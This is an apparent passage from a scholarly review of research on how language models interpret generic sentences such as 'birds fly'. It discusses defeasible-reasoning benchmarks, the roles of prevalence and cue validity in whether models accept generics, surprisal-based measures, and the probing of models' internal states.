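A cleaner test takes the generic as given and asks what follows from it. Kirkpatrick and Sterken did this with 28 models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama. They used 20 patterns of inference, most of them standard test problems for logics that allow exceptions. These are some of the patterns:

| Pattern | Premises | Conclusion | Can one infer it? |
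|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible modus ponens | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies. | Yes |
| Defeasible modus tollens | Adults have driving licenses. Mary doesn't have one. | Mary isn't an adult. | Yes |
| Defeat | Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. Tweety doesn't fly. | Tweety flies. | No |
| Penguin principle | Birds fly. Penguins don't fly. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly. | Yes |
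| Nixon diamond | Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not pacifists. Nixon is both. | Nixon is a pacifist. | No |
| Basic default reasoning | Heavy blocks are on the table. A and B are heavy. A is not on the table. | B is on the table. | Yes |

"Defeasible" means open to withdrawal, and modus ponens is the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". Under the penguin principle, a default about a narrower kind overrides one about a broader kind. In the Nixon diamond, neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subkind of the other, so the two defaults cancel out and no conclusion follows. In basic default reasoning, learning that one block is an exception should not change what one expects of another block.

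The last column gives the experts' answers, which ordinary people don't always share. For example, people often resist drawing a default inference about an individual that already breaks another rule. If dogs are hairy and have four legs, the experts conclude that a three-legged dog is hairy, but some people hesitate.

Each pattern had 20 versions about familiar kinds and 20 about invented ones, as in "Zarpies live in the ocean". The models had to answer only "yes" or "no". On the 15 patterns that Kirkpatrick and Sterken consider uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, and the best version of GPT-4 93.5%. A much smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, reached 92.7%. Ten models scored near or below 50%. The answers about invented kinds had an average correlation of 0.95 with those about familiar ones, so the models were not just recalling facts about birds and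 dogs.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken's 50% baseline is correct for random guessing between "yes" and "no", but a program that always answered "yes" would score roughly 80%, because "yes" is the right answer in 12 of the 15 patterns. Llama 2 Chat 13B scored 79.9% and Phi-2 scored 80.1%. These totals don't establish that either model always answered "yes", but they aren't evidence of default reasoning either. Claude 3 Opus scored 96.5%, which required getting at least about four in five of the "no" questions right.

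Some changes to the wording of the questions also affected the results. For basic default reasoning, replacing "infer" with "conclude" or "deduce" barely changed the pattern of answers. But when the premises came as one long "if" clause followed by "is it reasonable to conclude", the results no longer correlated with the original ones.

### Three questions about Tweety

A high score on these patterns doesn't show that a model separates "birds fly" from "all birds fly", since both of them support the conclusion that Tweety flies. Kirkpatrick and Sterken therefore wrote three matched versions of eight of the patterns. For defeasible modus ponens, the 28 models had these average scores over 20 questions of the same form as the one about Tweety:

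| Question | Right answer | Mean score | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", can we defeasibly infer "Tweety flies"? | Yes | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", does it deductively follow that "Tweety flies"? | No | 25.1% | 74.9% |
| From "all birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", does it deductively follow that "Tweety flies"? | Yes | 74.8% | 74.8% |

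The right answer to the second question is "no" because Tweety might be a penguin. The last column follows from the scores, since "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers. On average, the models answered "yes" just as often when the premise was "birds fly" as when it was "all birds fly".

Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either miss the difference between defeasible and deductive inference or misread generics as universal claims. They also found that models that scored higher on the first question tended to score lower on the second (a correlation of −0.68), and those that scored higher on the second tended to score lower on the third (−0.55).

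### Reading generics as "all", or just answering yes

A group of models that answered "yes" to 77% of such questions, ignoring the words "all" and "deductively", would score 77%, 23% and 77%, which is close to what the 28 models scored. A habit of answering "yes" would also explain the correlations, because a model that answers "yes" more often scores higher on the first and third questions and lower on the second. Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that models may have defaulted to "yes" in some patterns, including this one.

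The results for the defeat pattern show that the models weren't answering "yes" to everything. When told that birds fly, that Tweety is a bird and that Tweety doesn't fly, they usually refused, correctly, to infer that Tweety flies. They did so 87% of the time when the question was about defeasible inference and 90% of the time when it was about deduction. But they could still have been answering "yes" unless a premise directly denied the conclusion.

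The Nixon diamond is a better test of that habit, because no premise states whether Nixon is a pacifist. The Claude models got more than 80% of these questions right, and the GPT-4 models ranged from below 50% to 100%. So at least some models relied on more than that habit. The Nixon diamond was not among the eight patterns with three matched versions, so these results don't show how the models treat the word "all".

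Another problem with replacing the generic with "all" is that the premises then conflict in four of the patterns. In the defeat pattern, they become "all birds fly", "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety doesn't fly", which can't all be true. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the official answer is that "Tweety flies" does follow. The models scored 7% on this version, but most people would also answer "no" or object to the question. In basic default reasoning, "all heavy blocks are on the table" contradicts the premise that heavy block A isn't there, and the same happens in a version with an irrelevant fact added. In the fourth pattern, the premise that block A is "possibly an exception" also clashes with "all". Low scores in these four patterns therefore don't show that models misunderstand universal claims.

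The other four patterns have no such contradiction and all look like the Tweety example. The models scored 73% to 81% on the defeasible questions, 25% to 34% on the deductive questions with a generic, and 65% to 75% on the deductive questions with "all".

Still, the contradictory patterns contain a clue that the scores hide. These are the shares of "yes" answers that the scores imply for the three patterns about blocks:

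| Pattern | Generic, defeasible | Generic, deductive | "All", deductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic default reasoning | 59% | 39% | 30% |
| With an irrelevant fact | 61% | 45% | 32% |
| With a possible exception | 62% | 43% | 38% |

The models were 5 to 14 points more willing to draw the conclusion about block B when the premise was a generic than when it said "all". If they had read the generic as "all", the last two columns should match, as they do for Tweety. The difference makes sense if an exception is compatible with "heavy blocks are on the table" but contradicts "all heavy blocks are on the table". A simple habit of answering "yes" would not explain it. The models also answered "yes" 16 to 20 points less often when the question said "deductively", so they did not ignore that word.

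This is only tentative evidence that the models separate generics from universal claims. The figures are averages over 28 very different models, and Kirkpatrick and Sterken don't test whether these particular differences are larger than chance would produce. But the figures count against the idea that the models always treated the two kinds of premise as interchangeable.

The Tweety scores also have a more charitable explanation. Allaway and McKeown (2025) note in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* that data sets for testing reasoning often contain generics unintentionally. Someone who writes a logic exercise with the premise "cats are mammals" usually means "all cats are mammals". A model trained on many such exercises might treat a bare plural as universal when a question contains "deductively follow", but not in ordinary conversation.

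The matched sets lack a few questions that would help separate these explanations. For example, "all birds fly" and "Tweety flies" do not imply that Tweety is a bird, though neither premise rules it out. A model that tends to answer "yes" would get this wrong, while a model that reasons well but reads generics as universal claims would get it right.

### Reasoning in steps

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In Kirkpatrick and Sterken's experiment, it lowered the scores of 14 of the 18 models that had scored above 75% on the logic problems without it. The average change across the 18 was a fall of 11 points. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 16 points and Llama 2 Chat 70B lost 42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and the two versions of GPT-4o gained 5 and 17 points.

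Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the wrong answers of three models to find out why they were wrong. Some of the errors have more to do with the word "defeasibly" than with generics. In one question, the premises are that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank is a hummingbird that doesn't, and that Henry is another hummingbird. The model has to say whether one can defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably drinks nectar and that the inference is defeasible because it could be false, but then answered "no". It had drawn the right default inference but misunderstood the question.

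In another case, GPT-4 did treat a generic as a universal claim. The premises were that snerfs are happy and that quandles are not, and the question was whether snerfs who are quandles are happy. GPT-4 took "snerfs are happy" to mean that every snerf is happy, whatever else is true of it. It found a contradiction and answered "no". That answer is correct, but the reason is that the two defaults block each other. So neither a right nor a wrong answer is enough to show whether a model misread a generic.

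### Stronger, weaker or no different

Allaway and McKeown avoided yes-or-no questions. They told 12 models, for example, that cats sleep in trees and that a wumox is a cat, and drew the conclusion that wumoxes sleep in trees. They then added a fact and asked whether it made the conclusion more likely, less likely or neither. The full set has about 95,000 such questions, built from 8,726 generics about animals. The best and the worst of the models' habits are easiest to see in two of them:

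| Added information | Expected answer | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats. Leopards sleep in trees. | More likely | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Koalas are not cats. Koalas sleep in trees. | More likely | 94% | 0% |
| Cheetahs are cats. Cheetahs do not sleep in trees. | Less likely | 94% | 99% |
| Dogs are not cats. Dogs do not sleep in trees. | No impact | 0% | 100% |
| Cats sleep in beds. | No impact | 2% | 94% |

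Llama 3 almost never answered "no impact", and GPT-4o gave that answer too often. Offering three options had only replaced a bias toward "yes" with other biases. No model did well on every type of question. Llama 3 had the best F1 score, 0.64 out of 1. This score gives each of the three answers equal weight, so never using one of them lowers the score a lot. Llama 3's plain accuracy was 89%, because relatively few of the questions had irrelevant information.

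Some of the expected answers are also debatable. Allaway and McKeown put 390 of the questions to people, who gave the expected answer 79% of the time, or 96% without questions like the koala and cheetah ones. On the koala type, the annotators agreed with each other only half the time, so a model's score there means little. Unlike GPT-4o, the annotators mostly treated the leopards as support for the conclusion.

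GPT-4o's results on cheetahs and dogs are more impressive than its overall score suggests. Allaway and McKeown found that most models answered "less likely" more often when the added information contained "not", and they suspect that this helped the GPT-4 models on the cheetah questions. But the sentences about dogs contain even more negation, and GPT-4o correctly answered that they made no difference. Its answers seem to have depended on whether the exception belonged to the kind in question, as a default inference requires. The dog-type questions cover only 200 generics, though.

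In the questions closest to the case of Tweety the penguin, the models were told that a wumox is a cheetah, that cheetahs are cats and that cats sleep in trees, and then that cheetahs don't. Eight of the 12 models recognized at least 89% of the time that this last statement made it less likely that a wumox sleeps in trees. However, a model can recognize that new information weakens a conclusion without giving the conclusion up.

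### Tests of newer models

The difference matters a lot in *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), the closest test of newer models. The nine models include GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, four versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-32B. Each of 900 conversations sets out default rules about things with invented names, then adds facts one at a time. After each fact, the model is asked whether a conclusion holds, with "unknown" as a third option. In some conversations, it is also asked whether the fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. A program works out the correct answers from the structure of the rules.

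In the conversations about default rules, after GPT-5.1 had answered "yes", it was right about 97% of the time when the next fact supported that answer, but only 3.5% of the time when the next fact should have overturned it. GPT-5-mini recognized 95% of such facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new verdict only 20% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

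These figures may exaggerate the problem, because a model could also miss the correct verdict by changing its answer from "yes" to "unknown", which partly revises it. In whole conversations where the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer 43% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 2%. The order of the two questions also had a large effect. Gemma 4 31B identified 97% of weakening facts when it first said whether the conclusion held, but only 26% when it judged the fact first.

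Both GPT models did much better when the facts were about which kinds inherit a property from a broader kind. GPT-5.1's accuracy was only 25 points lower for facts that should overturn its answer than for facts that supported it, and GPT-5-mini showed almost no difference. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B wrongly changed their answers after fewer than 1% of facts about unrelated branches of the hierarchy, while the older Llama 3.1 8B did so after 36%. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did much better here than the 2023 models that stopped agreeing with generics after reading about hoes, although the two tests are quite different.

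Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. Without reasoning, its accuracy on default rules was 67 points lower for facts that should overturn its answer than for facts that supported it. With reasoning, the gap was less than one point. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found the opposite for most models, possibly because Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length, whereas most of the older models were only following an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning does not always close the gap, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and had a gap of 67 points.

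*ABD* (2026) tests eleven leading models on exceptions in formal logic. Each problem contains several small worlds in which a default rule fails for some objects, and the model has to write a compact rule that picks out the exceptions. The stronger models found valid rules so often that the researchers needed further measures to distinguish between those models. This shows that the models can describe exceptions, but they didn't have to work out that a claim like "birds fly" allows for penguins, because the defaults are formulas that explicitly allow exceptions.

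Neither of these tests compares a generic with the matching "all" sentence. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested reasoning models, or any model newer than those from 2024, on the three questions about Tweety. It is therefore unknown whether current models still respond to "birds fly" and "all birds fly" in the same way.

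## What makes a model accept a generic claim

The tests about Tweety take "birds fly" as true and examine what models infer from it. But a model must also judge whether a generic is true. It could base this on how many birds fly, as it would have to for "most birds fly", or on something about birds as a kind, such as whether flying sets them apart from other animals. If a model only counted, it would treat a generic as a quantified claim with the quantifier left out, and would not separate the two by their truth conditions. Researchers have investigated which basis models use by studying the ratings they give to generics and the probabilities they assign to words.

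### Prevalence and cue validity

Few mosquitoes carry malaria, so the prevalence is very low. But the cue validity, which is the probability that an insect carrying malaria is a mosquito, is very high. This may be why people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria".

In *Flexible Acceptance Condition of Generics from a Probabilistic Viewpoint*, Ryu, Yang and Park (2022) measured how people combine prevalence and cue validity when judging generics. They had 360 people rate generics from −3 (definitely reject) to +3 (definitely accept) and name the broader category they had in mind for comparison. Another 96 people rated either prevalence, from 0 to 100, or cue validity, from −3 to +3. For "ducks lay eggs", the prevalence question was how likely a duck one encounters is to lay eggs, and the cue validity question was how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck.

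Cue validity depends heavily on the comparison category. Few things that wear dresses are dolls, but a toy that wears a dress probably is one. The cue validity of "dolls wear dresses" was 2.00 when the question mentioned toys, compared with 0.47 in an earlier study that named no category.

Of the 84 generics, 20 put one category inside another, like "dogs are mammals", and for these acceptance mostly followed prevalence. The other 64 ascribe a feature to a kind. For them, Ryu and colleagues fitted this equation, in which A is acceptability, P prevalence and C cue validity:

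A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

The last term is the interaction. It is negative, so prevalence matters less as cue validity rises. These inputs are illustrative and don't come from real sentences:

| | Low cue validity (C = −1) | High cue validity (C = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare property (P = 20) | −1.81 + 0.80 − 1.16 + 0.20 = −1.97 | −1.81 + 0.80 + 2.32 − 0.40 = 0.91 |
| Common property (P = 90) | −1.81 + 3.60 − 1.16 + 0.90 = 1.53 | −1.81 + 3.60 + 2.32 − 1.80 = 2.31 |

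Changing a property from rare to common adds 3.5 points when cue validity is low but only 1.4 when it is high. A rare property can therefore support a generic claim if it is distinctive enough.

The equation is less accurate on some of the sentences that made generics puzzling. The predictions below come from applying it to the published average ratings, and they are approximate because the coefficients were published to only two decimal places.

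| Sentence | Prevalence | Cue validity | Predicted | People's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes carry malaria | 24 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Ducks lay eggs | 70 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Ducks are female | 52 | −0.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Lions have manes | 60 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Lions are male | 68 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Canadians are right-handed | 72 | −0.3 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

Cue validity correctly predicts people's judgments about lions. They thought a lion was more likely to be male than to have a mane, but they preferred the generic "Lions have manes" to "Lions are male."

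The duck example is more troubling because people, on average, thought a duck more likely to lay eggs than to be female, which is impossible. With a more realistic prevalence of 40, the equation would give "ducks lay eggs" 0.2, close to "not sure". So the equation predicts acceptance largely because people overestimated the prevalence.

Ryu and colleagues chose their prevalence question to measure people's expectations, which may come more from pictures of maned lions than from knowledge of zoology. But asking about a duck someone happens to meet is almost the same as asking whether Quacky the duck lays eggs, and the generic "ducks lay eggs" licenses that inference by default. People may expect Quacky to lay eggs because they already accept the generic, in which case the prevalence ratings partly measure what the equation is supposed to explain.

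High cue validity isn't always enough either. Assuming a prevalence of 2 and a cue validity of 3, the equation gives "humans are autistic" a score of 1.7, a clear acceptance. The 30 most distinctive properties in the study all made acceptable generics, but none was like this one. The study's worst failures were also about people. Participants rejected "engineers are male" and "teachers are female" although they thought both properties were common. Ryu and colleagues suggest that people easily think of counterexamples among humans, or are reluctant to endorse stereotypes.

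*When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment that found a simpler rule, in which people judge a generic mostly by how common the feature is within the group. The experiment showed 175 students how many members of two invented alien groups had some feature, then had them rate a generic about one of the groups. Prevalence within that group alone accounted for 66% of the variation in the ratings. Ratings were slightly higher when the feature was more common there than in the other group, but the two factors did not significantly interact. However, the groups never differed by more than 20 percentage points, so no feature was as distinctive as malaria is of mosquitoes. The students also saw the exact figures, which people don't have when they judge "lions have manes", and this may have made them rely more on prevalence.

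### Twelve models and the same questions

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* put Ryu and colleagues' three questions to twelve models. Six were small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger models, including GPT-4.1, that answered without reasoning, and two were reasoning models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The models rated the 84 original sentences and 732 generics that people had written on the web. The web generics have no human ratings, so they can show whether a model follows the human pattern but not whether it agrees with people.

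On the 64 feature sentences, the correlation between a model's acceptability ratings and people's ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Gemma 2 9B, one of the small models, had the highest correlation, and the reasoning models were in the middle. Newer or larger models were not reliably closer to people's ratings.

Both prevalence and cue validity affected the models' ratings, but the interaction between the two factors was weak. The researchers estimated it in four ways for each model, using either the model's own ratings of the two factors or averages over people or over similar models. Of the 48 estimates, 43 were in the same direction as in people, but only 14 were statistically significant, and none was significant in the opposite direction. The estimates come from the same twelve models and overlapping data, so they are much weaker evidence than 48 separate experiments.

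The interaction could also be an artefact of the rating scale, which stops at +3. A sentence that already scores high for prevalence has little room to gain from cue validity, and in an ordinary regression this can look like an interaction. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* also includes a regression that allows for the top of the scale. With the models' own ratings of the web sentences, the number of models with a significant interaction fell from four to one, and for seven of the twelve the estimate was zero or slightly positive. Ryu and colleagues also used an ordinary regression, so the interaction they found in people may have the same cause. The evidence for the main effects of prevalence and cue validity is stronger than the evidence that models trade one off against the other as people do.

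All twelve models accepted category sentences such as "dogs are mammals" more when they rated the property as more prevalent. The relationship was weaker for the web sentences, which included "raspberries are not bushes" and "rabbits are hind gut fermenters". It became stronger when the researchers kept only the sentences for which the models agreed on prevalence. Models may therefore use prevalence mainly when they have a clear estimate of it.

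The two factors explained 55% of the variation in people's ratings of the feature sentences, but only 3% to 42% of the variation in the models' ratings. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because the human ratings are averages over many people, while each model gave one whole number per sentence. Other factors may also have influenced the models' ratings.

### Properties that belong to the kind

One possible factor is whether the property is characteristic of the kind. This is close to Prasada's distinction between principled and statistical properties. Principled properties also tend to be more common among members of the kind, so a model that tracks only prevalence could appear to make the distinction.

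Hu and colleagues designed their study to rule this out. They checked whether each model's scores could still tell the two types of property apart once they took the human prevalence ratings into account. They first published the work in 2024, which is why the models are old:

| Model | How the researchers measured its judgment | Principled and statistical properties, with prevalence controlled |
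|---|---|---|
| BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT, GPT-2 | Similarity between the model's internal representations of "airplanes" and "have wings" | Difference largely disappeared |
| GPT-3.5 | Rating of "because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings" | Barely distinguished (t = 2.05, p = 0.04) |
| GPT-4 | The same rating | Clearly distinguished (t = 5.18, p < 0.00001) |

Later work sometimes cites only the first row. For example, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* describes the study as showing that models largely fail once prevalence is controlled. That is true of the six oldest models but not of GPT-4, whose success is an equally important result of the study.

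The study can't establish why GPT-4 succeeded. Hu and colleagues suggest that better prediction at larger scale may lead a model to learn what causes what. But the study tested older and newer models differently. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a sentence containing "because", but used only a similarity score for the older models, and such a score can't express a reason. BERT may have learned more than its similarity scores show. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same question, though, so the method doesn't explain the difference between those two.

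The newer results are mixed. All twelve models in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* rated principled properties as more characteristic overall, but the hard comparison is between "ducks lay eggs" and "cars have radios". People think a car is more likely to have a radio than a duck is to lay eggs, so a model that tracked prevalence would rate having a radio as more characteristic. With each model's own prevalence ratings controlled for, seven models still rated properties of the duck type as more characteristic. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gap was 3.4 points on a scale from −3 to +3. The other five models, including Llama 3.1 70B, showed no significant difference. The much smaller Qwen3-8B was among the seven, so size alone doesn't explain the results. With only twelve sentences of each type, the lack of a significant difference could also be due to chance.

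Characteristicness also helps explain which generics the models accept. For most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity accounted for only 3% to 24% of the variation in acceptance of the original feature sentences. Adding ratings of each property's characteristicness and strikingness raised this to between 33% and 50%, and nearly all of the increase came from characteristicness. It also explains why most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed" despite the high prevalence of right-handedness, since nearly all the models said that being right-handed is not characteristic of Canadians. On the web sentences, characteristicness had a consistent but small effect.

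### Danger makes little difference

Leslie's theory also gives special weight to striking properties, such as dangerous ones. The models distinguished striking properties from ordinary ones, for instance by rating carrying malaria as far more alarming than having a radio. But how striking a property was had almost no effect on which generics they accepted. Leslie's theory also requires danger to matter more when the property is rare, and no model showed this pattern. Several of the smaller models even rejected "rip tides drown swimmers", which people accept.

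A model that ignores danger may be more humanlike than Leslie's theory suggests, because the evidence that danger makes people more likely to accept generics is mixed. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" describes a property that is both dangerous and distinctive, so either danger or distinctiveness could explain why people accept it. Hermans and colleagues varied the two separately. Danger made a generic more acceptable only when about half the group had the property, and even then the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They found no effect at low prevalence, where Leslie's theory most depends on one. However, each student saw every level of prevalence, which may have drawn attention to the numbers and away from the danger.

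### Is the sentence true?

*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* also looked for factors in the models' own explanations. It asked the six small models to explain their reasoning before rating the 84 sentences, and compared the words in 1,510 explanations. "Correct", "known" and "fact" were characteristic of explanations that ended in acceptance, and "incorrect", "generalization" and "implies all" of those that ended in rejection.

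A model that rejects a generic because it "implies all" has read it as a universal claim, the same confusion that the deductive questions about Tweety seemed to reveal. But a word count can't show how often this happened, because an explanation such as "not all books are paperbacks" contains some of the same words and may be a reasonable objection to a bad generic. A model's explanation also may not describe what produced its rating.

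The researchers then had all twelve models rate how factually accurate each sentence was and how much it overstated the facts. Rated accuracy was the best predictor of acceptance in almost every model. On the web sentences, adding these two ratings often doubled the share of variation in acceptance that the researchers could explain.

This finding is less informative than it sounds, because "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "How factually accurate is this statement?" are similar questions, and the models answered both on a scale from −3 to +3. They did not treat the two as identical, since they rejected up to a quarter of the sentences they had rated accurate. But a model must already interpret "ducks lay eggs" in some way to judge whether it is accurate, so the factuality ratings leave open why a model judges a generic claim to be accurate.

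The models tended to rate a web sentence as more accurate when the property was common, distinctive or characteristic, but not when it was striking. The accuracy and overclaiming ratings also explained nearly all the variation in acceptance that prevalence, cue validity and characteristicness explained. The models may use these factors to decide whether a generic is true, and then accept it if they judge it true. The correlations fit that order but can't establish it, so the researchers also altered the models' internal states.

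The models were also less likely than people to accept generics whose exceptions have a rival property. People were nearly neutral on "ducks are female" and "lions are male", but almost every model rejected both and called them inaccurate. This fits Leslie's condition on exceptions, and prevalence alone would not easily explain why the models rejected "lions are male" so firmly.

### Measuring acceptance without asking

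Ratings depend on how a model understands a question and a scale. *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?* avoids both with a measure called p-acceptability, which compares how well different quantifiers fit a sentence. The researchers take a sentence such as "tigers have stripes" and make versions with "all", "most", "some" and no quantifier. For each version they compute the model's average surprisal over the words after the verb:

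H = −(1/n) Σ log p(word | everything before it)

Here n is the number of words or pieces of words in the property. The measure selects the version with the lowest H, however small the difference. Suppose a model gives "stripes" a probability of 0.30 after "all tigers have", 0.28 after "tigers have", 0.25 after "most tigers have" and 0.10 after "some tigers have". The surprisals are 1.74, 1.84, 2.00 and 3.32 bits, so the "all" version is selected.

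Leaving out the surprisal of the first words is essential. Collacciani and colleagues had found that the surprisal of whole sentences hardly changes with the quantifier. The researchers confirmed this, but found that the surprisal of the property alone did change with it.

To test the measure on real language, the researchers built ConGen, a set of 2,873 sentences, each with the text that came before it. Of these, 970 are bare generics and the rest begin with "all", "most" or "some". The sentences come from web text and from Reddit comments written in 2024, which were added so that at least some of the text would be new to the models. In three Mistral models, the best-fitting version of a sentence was most often the one the writer had used. When the writer had used "some", the version with "all" was rarely the best fit.

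The researchers then excluded the bare version to see which quantifier came closest to each generic. "All" and "most" were each closest about 40% of the time, and "some" about 18%. They call the last group weak generics and conclude that these usually don't describe anything dangerous. If so, claims about malaria-carrying mosquitoes, which dominate the philosophical debate, are unusual even among weak generics.

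The examples make me doubt that "some" reliably picks out weak claims. One of them is "ocean currents carry water over long distances", which is true of far more than a few ocean currents. The measure selects the quantifier that makes the property easiest to predict, and this depends on what people usually write after "all", "most" and "some". It doesn't test whether the quantified sentence means the same as the generic. For the same reason, the selection of "all" doesn't show that a model reads the generic as a universal claim. "All" was selected for "omnivores eat both plants and animals", where it is correct. The researchers note that confirming overgeneralization would take more detailed annotation.

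About 20 tokens of preceding text, roughly a sentence, improved the models' recognition of bare generics by around 20 percentage points, while random text from other documents didn't help. Sentences with quantifiers gained much less. Context barely changed the shares of generics that came closest to "all", "most" and "some". These results show that earlier text helps a model predict when a writer will leave the quantifier out. They are weaker evidence that context changes what the generic means, though changes in individual sentences could cancel out and leave the shares stable.

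*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* compared the two ways of measuring acceptance. It used the surprisal of the property in the bare sentence to score how acceptable the sentence is. In the six small models, this score correlated with people's ratings at 0.39 to 0.46, while the models' written answers to a direct question correlated at 0.51 to 0.84. The direct question worked better for judging single sentences because the probabilities also reflect how common and how long the words are. The best-fitting quantifier still tracked prevalence, with "all" fitting best for the most common properties and "some" for the rarest.

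### Can word statistics settle what generics mean?

Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026), in *Generics are not quantificational*, apply probabilities of this kind to the debate about Gen, the unpronounced quantifier. They conclude that generics don't carry information about quantities, even implicitly. They compared thousands of naturally occurring generics with quantified sentences. The models' probabilities reflected many known facts about what quantifiers mean, and differences in how generics and their quantified counterparts occur in text.

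The first finding shows that the method works. If models couldn't tell "all" from "some", we could conclude little from how they treat generics. The second finding is evidence against any theory that treats a generic as a sentence with an unstated "all" or "most", since such a sentence should behave roughly like one that includes the word.

But the conclusion assumes that a hidden quantifier would leave the same traces in text as a pronounced one, and defenders of Gen have good reason to reject that assumption. They typically compare Gen to "usually" or "generally", not to "all" or "most", and *Generics are puzzling* concedes that adverbs may be the better comparison. Some theories also define Gen by what is normal. No ordinary quantifier has that meaning, so these theories would predict a mismatch.

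Words with the same meaning can also appear in different contexts. "Doctor" and "physician", for example, differ much more in style than in what they refer to. People rarely write some true sentences, such as "some whales are mammals", because "whales are mammals" is more informative. A language model learns all of these patterns together, and its probabilities don't indicate which ones come from meaning.

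Linguists use facts about usage as evidence. For example, "ravens are black" doesn't answer a "how many" question, which people can notice without a language model. This suggests that generics don't state a quantity. But "ravens are usually black" isn't a good answer either, and "usually" is a quantifier on the standard view. So even this clear piece of evidence doesn't rule out Gen.

A theory of meaning based on word distributions can still give generics a quantifier. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020) presents such a theory, which a system can learn from text. Its generic quantifier is vague and takes less computation than precise ones such as "every". This would explain why children learn generics early and adults process them easily, two facts that Leslie takes to support a theory without Gen.

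The best evidence for Gen, a proposed hidden quantifier, concerns which meanings a single sentence can have. "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific" can be about typhoons or about the region, and the probability a model assigns to the sentence covers both readings. Researchers could put the sentence after passages that favour one reading or the other and check which continuations the model assigns higher probability to. That would show whether the model distinguishes the readings, but linguists would still have to debate whether a hidden quantifier best explains the difference.

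## Evidence from models' internal states

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers how it reached them, so they also probe and steer its internal states. A model often has several dozen layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones, so results can depend on which layer researchers choose.

### What a probe can show

To build a probe for generics, a researcher labels sentences as generic or particular, records the model's internal state for each one, and trains a simple classifier on some of those states. If the classifier labels the remaining sentences correctly, the internal states contain information that separates the two groups.

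But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, notes that later layers may not use the information a probe detects. The probe may also have picked up something that only correlates with the label, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from models that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the states for the objects changed the model's answer, although a probe found little information about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' states, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. So a probe's success or failure doesn't show whether a model uses a feature.

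*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by removing features from models' internal states. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed the output far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

Steering, which adds a direction (itself a list of numbers) to the internal state, also tests whether a model uses a feature. The best direction for steering may differ from the one a probe uses. Suppose an internal state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a generic claim or 0 for a particular one, plus random noise, and the second is almost the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels most of the noise. But the two kinds of claim differ on average only in the first number, and steering along the probe's weights would also change the second.

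*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives w = Σ⁻¹Δμ as the general formula for the weights of the best probe of this simple kind. Here Δμ is the difference between the two groups' average states, and Σ describes how the numbers in a state vary together within a group. In general, w and Δμ point in the same direction only if this variation does not tilt w away from Δμ.

### Early attempts with word vectors

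Govindarajan, Van Durme and White (2019), in *Decomposing Generalization*, tried to predict from word vectors whether a phrase is about a kind or a particular thing. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. They split the usual categories of statement into simpler properties:

| Statement | Type | The subject | The event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary ate oatmeal for breakfast today | Episodic | Particular | Particular |
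| Mary eats oatmeal for breakfast | Habitual | Particular | Not particular |
| Bishops move diagonally | Generic | A kind | Not particular |

Crowd workers judged whether each of 37,146 phrases referred to something particular, to a kind or to something abstract. A phrase could have more than one of these properties. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict the judgments from different types of information. These are the correlations between the predictions and the judgments:

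| Information available to the network | Refers to something particular | Refers to a kind |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector per word (GloVe) | 0.445 | 0.334 |
| Grammar and function words, such as "the" | 0.506 | 0.415 |
| A vector for the word in its sentence (ELMo) | 0.575 | 0.481 |
| All of these, plus dictionary features | 0.581 | 0.489 |

ELMo, an early language model, did better than the fixed vectors, as expected if context matters. But grammar and function words did nearly as well as ELMo, so much of what the network used from ELMo's vectors could have been grammar.

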